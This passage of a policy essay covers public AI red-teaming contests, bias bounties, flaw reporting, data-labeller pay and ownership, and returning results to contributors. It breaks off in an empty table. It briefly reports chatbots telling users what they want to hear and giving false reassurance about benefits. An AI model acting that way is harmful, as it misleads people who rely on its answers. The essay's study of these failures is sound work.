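When two annotators disagreed by at least two points on the four-point scale, a third read their reasons and gave a separate judgment. The project kept all three judgments and the reasons for them.

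These results suggest that outsiders or automated tools could carry out many of the attacks, while members of the group decide what counts as harm and grade a sample of the results. Members would still have to read insults, but they would not have to prompt a model to demean their own community. However, much of the satisfaction that Kim's participants described came from attacking the model successfully, so some might object to losing that part of the work.

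Average success rates also don't show whether members of a group find different failures. Someone who has had a payment stopped may think of a situation that no outsider would, even if members and outsiders succeed equally often. Weidinger and colleagues tested only in English and only for race and gender, so their results are weak evidence about disability and no evidence about languages that outsiders can't speak.

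### Public contests and what became of their findings

Some developers have opened their models to much larger groups. In August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight language models over two and a half days at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The models came from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The White House supported the event, which *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) described as the first public assessment of its kind. SeedAI, one of the organizers, flew in 220 students from 18 states, according to the slides *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.

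The organizers' own report had authors from Google, Cohere and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs such events. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary, which argues for open testing. When developers test in private, they define what a safe model is and then check their own work. The wider public can supply context that the designers lack, especially for social harms, which are hard to define in advance.

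Participants held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. They found it fairly hard to make chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found*. The organizers also noticed that ordinary users can get a false answer without trying, because when people tell a chatbot about their preferences and circumstances, it may respond with what they want to hear. A worried claimant could get answer B, with its false reassurance, in this way.

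The summary mentions no specific fix. It presents the conversations as a benchmark for companies to measure their models, but the data don't show which company's model wrote which answer. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. Companies may well have corrected faults privately, but an outsider can't check whether the model behind a given answer has improved.

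Letting in more people didn't make the tests resemble ordinary use, either. Real users often complained about bad advice, which red-teamers hardly looked for. Weidinger and colleagues sorted four sets of conversations by subject, including one of real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with 0.4% of the sampled DEF CON conversations (16 of 3,883) and 1.3% of those from Google DeepMind's own exercise. The clusters may partly reflect writing style, but the gap is very large.

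The next DEF CON contest, in 2024, asked participants to find flaws that the model's documentation didn't mention. A prizewinner explains this task in *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Comparing findings with a written description makes them easier to assess, but a developer can sometimes resolve such a flaw by correcting the description without changing the model. CSET's researchers also went to the convention to find out how companies ensure that red-teaming prevents harm, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*.

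Most testing covers universal risks and pays too little attention to non-Western settings, according to *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. IMDA believes no single organisation can test every language and culture, so in late 2024 it worked with Humane Intelligence to bring together more than 350 participants across nine countries. They tested four models for stereotypes in English and eight Asian languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The argument for local testers is very strong here, because someone who doesn't know Malay can't judge an insult in it.

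The models produced culturally offensive answers in English and in the regional languages. IMDA published the results to urge developers to fix their models, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*. No developer seems to have publicly credited a particular fix to the exercise.

Repeating the test could have shown whether the stereotypes people reported a year earlier had become less common. Instead, the 2026 exercise, with over 80 participants from 14 countries, looked for leaks of private data from AI applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). That was a reasonable choice for a regulator facing new risks. IMDA staff told GovInsider, in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that safeguards that seem robust in English can fail unnoticed in other languages.

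Public red-teaming events can benefit participants even if no model changes. In February 2024, an event in Greenwood, Tulsa, combined testing with discussion of how AI might be used in important areas of Black life. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, and found that such events also teach people to live with AI and to watch for its failures. Kim's participants valued a similar wariness.

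Singh and colleagues also see an imbalance of power in these events, because members of the public evaluate systems that companies have already built and can't shape those still in development. They ask whether the public is being protected or used as a resource. Organizers usually gather people, give them access to a system and ask them to provoke bad behaviour. Somebody then analyses the evidence to reduce that behaviour. The public mostly takes part before this last step, when findings might lead to fixes.

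### Who decides what to look for

The person who writes the instructions decides much of what testers will find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Some instructions told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and defined it in detail.

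To measure the effect of such differences, the researchers adapted five real sets of instructions, including the ones from Kim's study, into 45 versions that varied the kind of harm named and how precisely it was named. An AI model then used each version to attack five models, including a copy of itself. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to a different target model, which shifted them by about 1.31.

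Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions explicitly defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. These two results are less certain than the first, because the instructions with examples or definitions also differed from the others in other ways. For psychological harm, attacks succeeded most often when the instructions named one specific harm, but the opposite was true for physical harm and harm to people's autonomy.

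No people took part in these simulations, and a human tester can ignore an instruction or notice something that nobody asked about. Even so, Feffer and colleagues' point applies to any exercise. A test can't certify the absence of harms that nobody was told to look for. If a developer asks claimants to make the benefits chatbot insult them and they report few insults, the developer still won't know whether the chatbot gives false advice on earnings. If claimants had helped to write the instructions, they might well have made checking that advice the priority.

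Communities seldom get that chance. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They conclude that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user. Answer B would be easy to miss on all three counts, because it contains no offensive words, nobody attacked the model to get it, and it harms only someone whose income depends on the rules. The paper's review of earlier research also finds that affected communities are often absent from safety evaluations or have only a token role.

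### Bias bounties

In a bias bounty, a company invites the public to submit examples of bias in its system and scores them by its own rules. Some members of Queer in AI, a group of LGBTQ+ researchers, entered one that Twitter ran in 2021 and were disappointed that the rules missed common harms to queer people. In *Bound by the Bounty*, Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023) describe the workshop they then held at a 2022 conference on AI fairness, where nine teams of about three to five people criticized bounties and tried to redesign them.

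Six teams discussed the risks of using AI systems or taking part in bounties. To report a harm, people may have to relive it, and the report may reveal that they are queer. One team asked, "Are bug bounties exploitative? People have to experience biases". Another wanted reports to be anonymous, with extra safeguards for young people.

Participants also worried about how a company would rank the reports. If it judges severity by how many users a problem affects, harms to a small group will always look minor. A harm that exposes a few people to violence could rank below a mistake that slightly annoys millions. Scoring rules can also leave out the most important objection, that a system shouldn't exist. Several participants wanted to be able to raise it, but a bounty only covers faults in a system that the company intends to keep.

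Dennler and colleagues conclude that communities should own bounties, and that bounties can't be an effective form of auditing while companies hold so much more power. Participants' proposals included giving communities a veto over AI systems. The paper's conclusion goes further than the workshop's evidence, since only three of the nine teams discussed how bounties should be run. The participants were also attending an academic conference on AI, so they probably had more technical knowledge and more interest in governance than most queer people who use chatbots.

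Some participants defended bounties. One team called them a nice way to open up the search for harms, and another said that developers can't anticipate everything. Developers make a similar argument. In earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues, medical professionals who joined tests of healthcare AI found clinical risks that technical teams had missed, which gives the argument some support. But finding more harms doesn't give testers any say over what happens to their reports.

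Even testers who want to report a flaw may have trouble doing so. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize a proposal by 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and other fields. They report that independent testers lack legal protection and that many never report the flaws they find. Others tell only one developer, although similar models often share a flaw. Companies that include AI in their bug bounties often limit them to security problems, and many just provide an email address for reports.

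Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith, and to accept anonymous reports, which would reduce the risk of outing someone. They also want a coordination centre to send each report to every company concerned, so a claimant who discovered answer B could reach both the supplier of the benefits chatbot and the developer of the underlying model. The standard report would explain how to reproduce the fault and, ideally, how often it occurs, so anyone could later ask the chatbot the same question and see whether the answer had changed.

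## Pay, working conditions and ownership

Hired raters and testers earn a wage, while someone who reports a flaw to a developer unasked may get nothing. Wages are the easiest return to measure, and they vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October 2026 recruiters were advertising that rate for lawyers to teach and grade models. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a 2021 International Labour Organization estimate that data workers earned an average of $3.30 an hour and freelance platform workers $7.60.

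Part of the pay gap between lawyers and other annotators reflects what they could earn elsewhere. A lawyer can bill a client for the same hour, so an AI lab has to compete with that rate. Someone who has lived on benefits may spot false reassurance in a model's answer as quickly as a lawyer would, but will probably accept $15 an hour. Wages are therefore a poor measure of what a person's judgment is worth to a developer.

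### Labelling toxic text in Nairobi

Perrigo (2023) documented the best-known case in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drawing on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen Sama employees labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Their labels helped train a detector for toxic text, which OpenAI later built into ChatGPT.

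OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2, or 11–16% of the contract rate. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, but that was before any tax, so the comparison makes the labellers' pay look slightly worse than it was. Sama said that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but wouldn't say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It added that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

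The contracts were worth about $200,000, but the work ended early and OpenAI never paid the full amount. At $12.50 an hour, the full $200,000 would have covered 16,000 hours of work, for which the labellers would together have taken home roughly $21,000 to $32,000. OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion when Perrigo's article appeared. Doubling the labellers' pay would have cost OpenAI very little, provided Sama passed the money on.

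The workers and Sama disagreed even more about mental health support and workload. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and that counselling was rare and unhelpful because of pressure to be productive. Three said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70, and that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that it had understood workers could opt out without penalty.

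Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned. It blamed a separate image-collection project, in which OpenAI's instructions included some illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work without the monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and others lost their jobs. Managers told the labellers that Sama didn't want to expose them to such content again. The labellers replied that they supported their families with this work.

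### Where money and responsibility drop out

Sama employed its labellers, but many data workers find tasks through online marketplaces, which treat them as independent contractors. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of Europe, Africa and Latin America, found that data workers had no access to AI companies' wealth and resources, whether they were employees or contractors. Marketplace workers in France felt alone and had few chances to learn from each other. The power gap between workers and clients was widest in Venezuela, where fierce competition for tasks pushes pay down.

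Payments can also take a long time to arrive. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a worker says each payment goes from the task platform UHRS to a second company, Clickworker, which holds it for 39 days. It then goes to PayPal, and the worker has to wait until the start of the next month to receive it on a card. The worker had to buy the card from the post office because the banks they contacted no longer dealt with PayPal. Many of the study's participants had earned less than $10 in the previous three months, though that may reflect a shortage of tasks as much as low rates.

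Some of the work is unpaid. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, lists waiting for tasks, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protection among workers' complaints. If someone waits 20 minutes without pay for every hour of paid tasks, a rate of $15 an hour works out to $11.25. The developer may never find out about the waiting, because it pays the vendor for completed work.

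A long chain also makes it harder to tell who should fix problems. A labeller whom Sama refused a private counselling session had no obvious way to raise this with OpenAI, even if both companies described their contract accurately. Workers can sometimes sue the vendor's client. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that former Facebook moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although outsourcing companies had employed them. Their claims concern social media, but developers that buy labels through vendors have a similar arrangement.

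Disclosure would help outsiders compare developers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives a developer a point for publishing the wages of people who create its data, including red-teamers. A developer can also get the point by stating that it doesn't pay these people, so the point doesn't show that a developer pays well.

### Hourly rates and local floors

The same dollar amount is worth more in some countries than in others, so it helps to compare rates with local minimum wages. The last row is an invented project, which also appears in the ledger below.

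| Workers | Hourly pay | Local minimum | Pay as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama's labellers, Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32–2.00 | $1.52 | 0.9–1.3 |
| Kim and colleagues' red-teamers, South Korea | $15–19 | About $7 | 2.1–2.7 |
| Rural workers for Karya, an Indian nonprofit, 2023 | About $5 | About $0.25 | Nearly 20 |
| Benefit claimants, United States (invented) | $15 | $7.25 | 2.1 |

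A high multiple of the minimum wage can simply mean that the legal minimum is very low. Karya's workers have by far the highest multiple but earn a third of what the South Korean testers did. The invented $15 rate is about twice the US federal minimum but below California's. Hourly rates also don't show how many hours people get. Someone who earns 20 times the minimum wage for six hours still needs another income for the rest of the month.

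### Workers organise

Pay for this kind of work in Kenya doesn't seem to have improved much. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), an article about the country's Data Labelers Association, reports that Kenyans are still underpaid for the work behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots. Scale AI, a large data vendor, has also been accused of spying on its AI trainers (Euronews, *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?*, 2026).

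In late November 2026 more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, which aims to connect data workers around the world. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that participants wanted more visibility and recognition for their work. Many can't talk about it because their contracts include gag clauses. An experienced worker from Venezuela advised newcomers to start by talking to others and collecting information.

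The initiative plans training, support for labour disputes and possibly a global congress in autumn 2027. It currently depends on funding from a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam. Its stated models are the Kenyan association, strikes by content moderators in Spain, and works councils in Germany at TikTok and the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus. Unlike a voluntary association, which has to persuade a company to talk to it, a German works council has legal rights to information and consultation.

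### A $6,000 ledger

Suppose a vendor recruits 200 claimants to rank answers for the benefits chatbot. Each works for two hours at $15 an hour, so together they earn $6,000. They produce 12,000 comparisons, and the vendor charges the developer $10,000. The developer trains the chatbot on the comparisons, reuses them in two other models, and then licenses a copy of the data to another company for $20,000.

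| Event | Effect on the developer | Each claimant receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants rank the answers | Pays $10,000 | $30 |
| Developer trains the benefits chatbot | Gets a better product, value unknown | $0 |
| Developer reuses the data in two more models | Saves up to $20,000 on new data | $0 |
| Developer licenses a copy | Earns $20,000 | $0 |

The claimants got a reasonable wage for their two hours. The developer then earned twice what it had originally spent from the licence alone, without anyone ranking another answer. This happens because, as Annamalai and Sanjaya explain in Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, a person can do only one task at a time, but a company can copy a recording of that task at almost no cost and use it for years.

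The economists Annamalai and Sanjaya describe a garment factory in Karur, India, where 60 of the 200 workers wear cameras so that machines can learn from their movements. One man irons clothes with a camera on his forehead and earns about ₹10,000 a month on top of his wages. The economists don't call this exploitation, because such work can be a real help to people with few other options. They want contracts to separate payment for the recording from rights over its reuse.

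People who create data rarely share in its later value. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) analysed 73 public data deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. Most of the value went to companies that gather and resell data, and documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. The terms of many deals were also secret.

Even a developer that wanted to share would have trouble working out how much. The $20,000 licence fee is easy to divide, but the comparisons' contribution to the three models is harder to measure. The developer could train the benefits chatbot with and without the comparisons and compare the results, but this can be badly misleading when another dataset has the same effect. Suppose getting rid of answer B is worth $100,000 to the developer, and a second group of claimants has produced a similar dataset that would also be enough to do it. Removing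 either dataset alone makes no difference, so each appears worthless, even though removing both would cost the developer $100,000.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging what each dataset adds over every order in which the developer could have added them. Whichever dataset comes first adds $100,000 and the other adds nothing, so each is worth $50,000. But with 200 individual claimants, the developer would in principle have to retrain the model on an unmanageable number of combinations, so it would have to settle for a rough estimate.

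Revenue may be the wrong measure. If the chatbot stops giving answer B, some claimants avoid losing a payment, but the benefits office may pay the developer the same fee. The developer's accounts would then omit the most valuable effect of the rankings.

The contract would also have to specify whether to deduct the original wages from the claimants' share of the licence fee. Without a deduction, a 10% share would give them another $2,000, or $10 each. But if the contract treated the $6,000 in wages as an advance, like a publisher's advance to an author, they would get nothing more until their share passed $6,000. Rättzén (2025), in *Bridging the Workers’ Data Value Gap*, separates two legal questions: how much of a work's value comes from its use as data, and how to take account of what the worker has already earned.

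### Does the wage settle it?

A developer could reasonably object that the claimants agreed to $15 an hour and got it. They also took no financial risk. They would have kept their $6,000 even if the chatbot had failed or their comparisons had never been used in a final model, which Lambert thinks is true of many datasets.

Royalties could also leave people worse off. Suppose the developer offers $12 an hour plus the 10% share, instead of $15 an hour. For two hours' work, a claimant would get $34 if the $20,000 licence goes ahead and $24 if it doesn't. On average, this beats a certain $30 only if the chance of a licence is above 60%. Someone short of money might sensibly prefer the $15 an hour. An unexpected royalty might also count as income that a claimant has to report to the benefits office.

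A wage can fully compensate the person who earns it, particularly if the contract specifies what else the developer may do with the data and the wage reflects those uses. This is hard to do when the developer doesn't know how it will use the data in three years.

A wage also does nothing for claimants outside the 200, who may suffer as well if the second company uses the rankings to flag suspicious claims. Royalties would be worse in one respect, because the 200 would then profit from a use that harms the others. Those other claimants mainly need a say over who gets the licence, which they could have without a share of the revenue.

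### What Karya's workers have earned

Karya has tried to combine higher wages with royalties. It pays mostly low-income people to produce speech recordings and other data on their phones, and sells the data to companies and governments. TIME reported in 2023 that Karya's first hundred sign-ups were all men from a dominant caste, so it now recruits through local charities that can reach poorer and more marginalized people.

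In *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025), the nonprofit's co-founder explains how it divides the money from dataset sales. If Google pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. If Microsoft later buys a copy for $100, the workers get all of it. On these terms, the claimants in the ledger would have received another $100 each when the developer licensed their rankings.

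Sama's labellers took home 11–16%, far below the 75% share at Karya, but Sama also had to cover offices, supervisors and benefits. Karya's workers use their own phones, and in 2023 grants paid the salaries of all Karya's full-time staff. A company without donors would probably struggle to match 75%, although it could still pay out much more than 16%.

By 2023 Karya had distributed $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 workers, an average of $29 each. Average wages were similar, with nearly $800,000 shared among some 30,000 people. None of them had reached the $1,500 limit on individual earnings. The main problem was a shortage of work. On one project about tuberculosis, villagers ran out of tasks after about six hours, having earned just under $50 including bonuses. For one of them, a teacher named Chandrika, that was about as much as she made from a month of teaching after bus fares.

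Three years later the nonprofit is much bigger, but average earnings per worker are still small. Karya reports that by July 2026 it had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers, which comes to no more than about $22 each. Some have earned far more, including a woman in Andhra Pradesh who has earned $2,762. Karya's figures don't include a total for royalties. Annamalai and Sanjaya describe the royalty payments as thin, and say that commercial buyers would rather buy data outright than keep track of continuing claims.

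Karya's other aims also limit royalties. About 48,000 people contributed to Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects that Karya and its partners are making freely available, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025*. This should help developers build better tools for speakers of those dialects, but nobody will pay for data they can download for free. Chopra also expects more buyers to want exclusive datasets as the work becomes more specialised. An exclusive buyer might pay ten times as much, but Karya could not resell the data.

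In *Can data work be fair for all, Mr. Seshadri?*, an interview for the German development ministry (BMZ), Karya's technology chief, Vivek Seshadri, suggests that companies could pay for data as they do for software subscriptions, for as long as it is useful to them. However, a software company can cut off a customer who stops paying, while a company that stops paying for data would still have the model trained on it.

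Workers can also gain skills, but these are useful only if there is more work that requires them. Karya offers training to prepare people for better-paid tasks such as evaluating chatbots. But it reports that its top 1% of earners differ from the rest in having continuous access to work and progressing to better tasks, not in education. People who contribute to a single two-hour exercise are unlikely to gain much this way.

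### When higher pay adds pressure

Raising pay creates the opposite concern, that poor people will feel unable to turn down harmful work, which research ethicists call undue inducement. Sama's $70 bonus was a plausible case, since it was about 41% of a junior labeller's basic monthly salary of $170. Workers were supposedly free to opt out without penalty, but anyone who moved to other tasks would presumably have lost the bonus.

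However, paying less wouldn't have made the passages easier to read, and people who need the money might have accepted the work anyway. It would be better to reduce the harm directly and remove the financial penalty for stopping. For example, Sama could have let people switch to milder material at the same pay. Kim and colleagues did both by screening applicants and giving full pay to anyone who stopped early. Karya goes further by refusing traumatic content moderation, and had turned down four such offers by 2023. This protects its workers but makes the decision for them, which Sama's labellers objected to when their employer did it.

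Sama's late founder argued against higher pay in 2018, saying it could disrupt local economies. Many data workers told TIME's reporter that this was a convenient story for companies profiting from their labour. Karya pays very high rates by local standards, but its results don't show whether higher pay is disruptive, because most people have worked too few hours for the money to have much effect.

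### Voting for nothing

Some of the most widely used preference data comes from people who are not paid. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that AI companies follow closely. The companies also receive data from comparisons involving their own models and can use it for training.

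*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It estimates that developers of proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source ones. The site showed some companies' models more often than others and let a few companies test many versions privately, including Meta, which tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

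Arena data is valuable for training. When the researchers raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site and had complained that voters saw one of them too rarely. LMArena disputed the study, objecting in part that the lowest figure for open models' share leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. Counting both kinds brings the share to 38.6%, still well below that of proprietary models.

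The site's owners have since built a large business on the votes. In September 2025 they launched a paid evaluation service that draws on users' feedback (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). Annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

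Arena's arrangement with its voters has some features of extraction, since voters supply effort and judgment while the company and its clients keep the revenue and the control. But voters also get immediate free use of leading models and can consult the ranking. Arena says it has tens of millions of visitors a month. If the number were 20 million, revenue of $100 million a year would come to about 42 cents per visitor per month, before any costs. Many voters would probably consider free access a fair exchange for that amount.

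Most of the other complaints about extraction don't apply either. Arena's voters aren't a marginalized group that researchers have approached too often, and one voter's choices don't reveal much about anyone else. The unequal division of the data mainly hurts smaller and open developers. A summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website suggests treating all online activity that creates data as labour, even clicking "like". That may be a good argument for sharing AI's profits widely, perhaps through taxes, but if "extractive" covers every click, the word no longer distinguishes groups with a particular grievance.

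Arena could still be extractive for some of its users. If a claimants' organisation asked its members to spend an evening asking Arena questions about benefits, their prompts and votes would contain knowledge from people with much more to lose than other users. AI companies could train on that knowledge, and the organisation would have no obvious way to set terms for its use.

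## Reporting results back to contributors

A claimant who has spent two paid hours ranking answers for the benefits chatbot may still wonder what became of the rankings. The developer could give contributors like this one four different things:

- their own data, such as the rankings and comments they submitted
- the overall findings, for example that most claimants rejected answer B, the false assurance that part-time work never affects benefits
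- an account of what the developer changed and which suggestions it turned down, with reasons
- a chance to dispute the developer's interpretation before it acts.

A developer can send contributors their own data and the overall findings without telling them that it ignored both. Contributors have influence only if they can dispute the results before the developer makes its decisions, since a later report describes decisions already made.

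Most of the evidence comes from health research and mainly concerns overall findings. People who rank chatbot answers may be less curious about such findings than patients, since a trial may bear on a patient's own illness. But MacDuffie, Wilfond and Kraft (2025), in *Revisiting the Obligation to Share Aggregate Results with Research Participants*, argue that researchers may owe people results most when a study offers them no direct benefit and recruits them by appealing to their wish to help. Public invitations to help shape an AI model appeal to much the same wish.

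### What trial participants want and what they get

Bagita-Vangana, Unger and Thriemer (2025), in *Current global practice and implications for future research on disseminating health research*, reviewed 96 studies and found that most participants thought researchers should share results whatever the outcome. But participants differ in which results they want. Of 81 cancer trial participants in the UK, 70% wanted the overall results and 69% their own, but only 43% wanted both.

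Surveys like these probably overstate demand for results, because people who ignore researchers' letters don't answer surveys either. For *Closing the loop*, Gallant, Paranavitana and colleagues (2026) tried to reach 641 people two to four years after a trial of antiseptics for fracture surgery. Of the 181 who took part, 170 wanted the results. Those 170 were about 96% of the people who answered the question but 27% of everyone the team tried to reach. Most of the others never replied, and they may have been uninterested or changed their email address.

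When people have to ask for results, many don't. Bruhn, Cowan and colleagues (2021) report in *Providing trial results to participants in phase III pragmatic effectiveness RCTs* that all 8,941 women in the UK part of a trial of antibiotics in pregnancy could request the results, and 20% did.

Researchers often intend to share results with participants but do little to reach them. In *Health researchers' experiences, perceptions and barriers related to sharing study results*, 64.5% of 414 US researchers said that studies should always share results with participants, yet 60.8% had helped lead a study that didn't. Raza, Bruhn and Gillies (2020), in *Dissemination of trial results to participants in phase III pragmatic clinical trials*, checked the plans of 1,404 UK trials. About 88% of the plans included sharing results, but only 19% of those involved contacting participants. Nearly all the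 rest relied on participants to find the results themselves.

The UK has since made this a legal duty for medicine trials. From 28 April 2026, sponsors must offer participants a plain summary of the results, as Collett explains in *Clinical trials regulations*. They normally have 12 months from the end of the trial to do this, according to the Health Research Authority's *offering to share a summary of results with participants*. The duty doesn't cover people who rank chatbot answers.

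Studies that communities help to run seem to return findings much more often. Bagita-Vangana and colleagues cite a 2010 review in which 63 of 65 authors of such studies said they had returned findings to community participants. These authors were describing their own conduct, so the true figure may be lower.

### Delivering the results

Mailing participants a printed summary of results worked better than relying on a web page in Show RESPECT, a randomised trial (South, Joharatnam-Hogan and colleagues, 2021, *Testing approaches to sharing trial results with participants*). The trial included 384 surviving patients and 43 UK hospitals that had taken part in ICON8, an ovarian cancer trial. Every patient got a letter with the address of a web page about the results. The researchers randomly assigned each hospital to a basic or a fuller page, to a printed summary or none, and to an invitation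 to join an email list or none. A month later they sent questionnaires to 275 of the women, and 180 replied.

| Outcome | Printed summary | No printed summary |
|---|---|---|
| Found out the results, among those who wanted them | 94% | 83% |
| Satisfied with how they heard, among those who found out | 80% | 61% |

The fuller web page had no clear effect on satisfaction, and nobody joined the email list. Only three women opted out of the printed summary. The printed format may not fully explain this difference, because the women received the summary by default but had to sign up for the email list. Their average age was 67, and 40% used the internet less than daily. Among Gallant's fracture patients, 78% preferred an online link. People recruited online by a developer could probably get their results online too, as long as the developer sends them the results.

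The ICON8 trial found no benefit from the newer chemotherapy schedules. Of the women who returned a questionnaire, 16% found the results upsetting, but only 3% regretted learning them. These figures may be a little low, because hospitals left out women who were too ill to contact and about a third of the questionnaires never came back. Results can be more upsetting when they suggest that taking part caused harm. Bagita-Vangana and colleagues describe women who felt strong regret and guilt on learning that a trial of antibiotics in pregnancy had led to poorer outcomes for their babies.

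Someone who ranked chatbot answers is unlikely to find the results very painful, but a red-teamer might be upset to learn that a model still insults people like them. MacDuffie and colleagues think worries about harming participants by sharing results are sometimes justified but often paternalistic, since participants could come across the published paper anyway. They suggest letting people decline results on the consent form, and consulting an advisory board when results might stigmatize a group.

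People can also misunderstand results without realising it. In Gallant's study, 97% said the summary was easy to understand, but 62% chose a wrong interpretation or weren't sure. Patients had helped design the posters. Bruhn and colleagues found such involvement in only four of 33 studies. A developer that writes "we updated our rules using your feedback" could easily lead a contributor to believe that it adopted their own suggestion. It could check by asking a few contributors what they think the sentence means.

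### Following a contribution into a model

To tell contributors what changed because of their input, a developer has to be able to trace it. Tracing is easiest with written rules. In 2023, Anthropic and its partners drew up a constitution from public statements, rewording "Never sexually harass" as "The AI should never sexually harass users". Huang and colleagues published the anonymised input and the code they used to select statements. With that material, the organisers could have told each contributor how a statement scored and whether they had cut, merged or reworded it. For example, they could have told someone that their statement scored 0.70 and the cutoff was 0.723.

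OpenAI's CoVal dataset of criteria for good answers is nearly as easy to follow. One criterion on universal basic income in the full version proposed payments that keep people from starving but don't cover all their bills, so that they still have a reason to work. The shorter version condenses this into a criterion about work incentives that mentions subsistence-level payments. The person who suggested the original criterion could still recognise their idea in the shorter one.

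A single ranking is much harder to trace. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 raters preferred the answer with the remark about laziness, and the reward model learned a gap of 2.20 in its favour. If one of the ten objectors hadn't taken part, the gap would have been ln(90/9), or 2.30, and the predicted share of raters choosing that answer would have risen from 90% to 90.9%. That difference would probably be lost in the random variation between training runs. If none of the ten had taken part, nothing in the data would have limited the gap. A developer therefore can't honestly tell one objector how their ranking changed the chatbot, but it may be able to tell the group how their rankings did.

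A developer can show a group how its data affected a model by training the model with and without that data and comparing the results. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a Montréal project that comes close to this. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped build a dataset of 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces. The comparisons covered six criteria, drawn from 634 concepts that the communities had defined. Mushkani used the comparisons to fine-tune an image generator, and residents at a workshop then judged its images against those of the original model.

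| Residents' judgment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the fine-tuned model | 700 | 33% |
| Preferred the original | 300 | 14% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52% |

Residents who had a preference chose the fine-tuned model 70% of the time, but just over half of the judgments were neutral. Mushkani treats this neutrality as information for whoever governs the system, and a developer could also report a mixed result like this to contributors. The comparison shows the effect of the whole dataset, but it can't show what any one organisation added or whether the same number of comparisons from other people would have worked as well.

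Red-teaming results are easier to trace than rankings because the developer can keep the prompt and run it again. If the fault is gone, the developer can tell the tester, even if it can't be sure that the tester's report led to the fix.

### What AI projects have told contributors

The table compares five exercises. "None reported" means that the published accounts mention nothing of the kind, which doesn't rule out a private email.

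| Exercise | Data published | Contributors contacted again | Rejected proposals explained | Interpretation checked with contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
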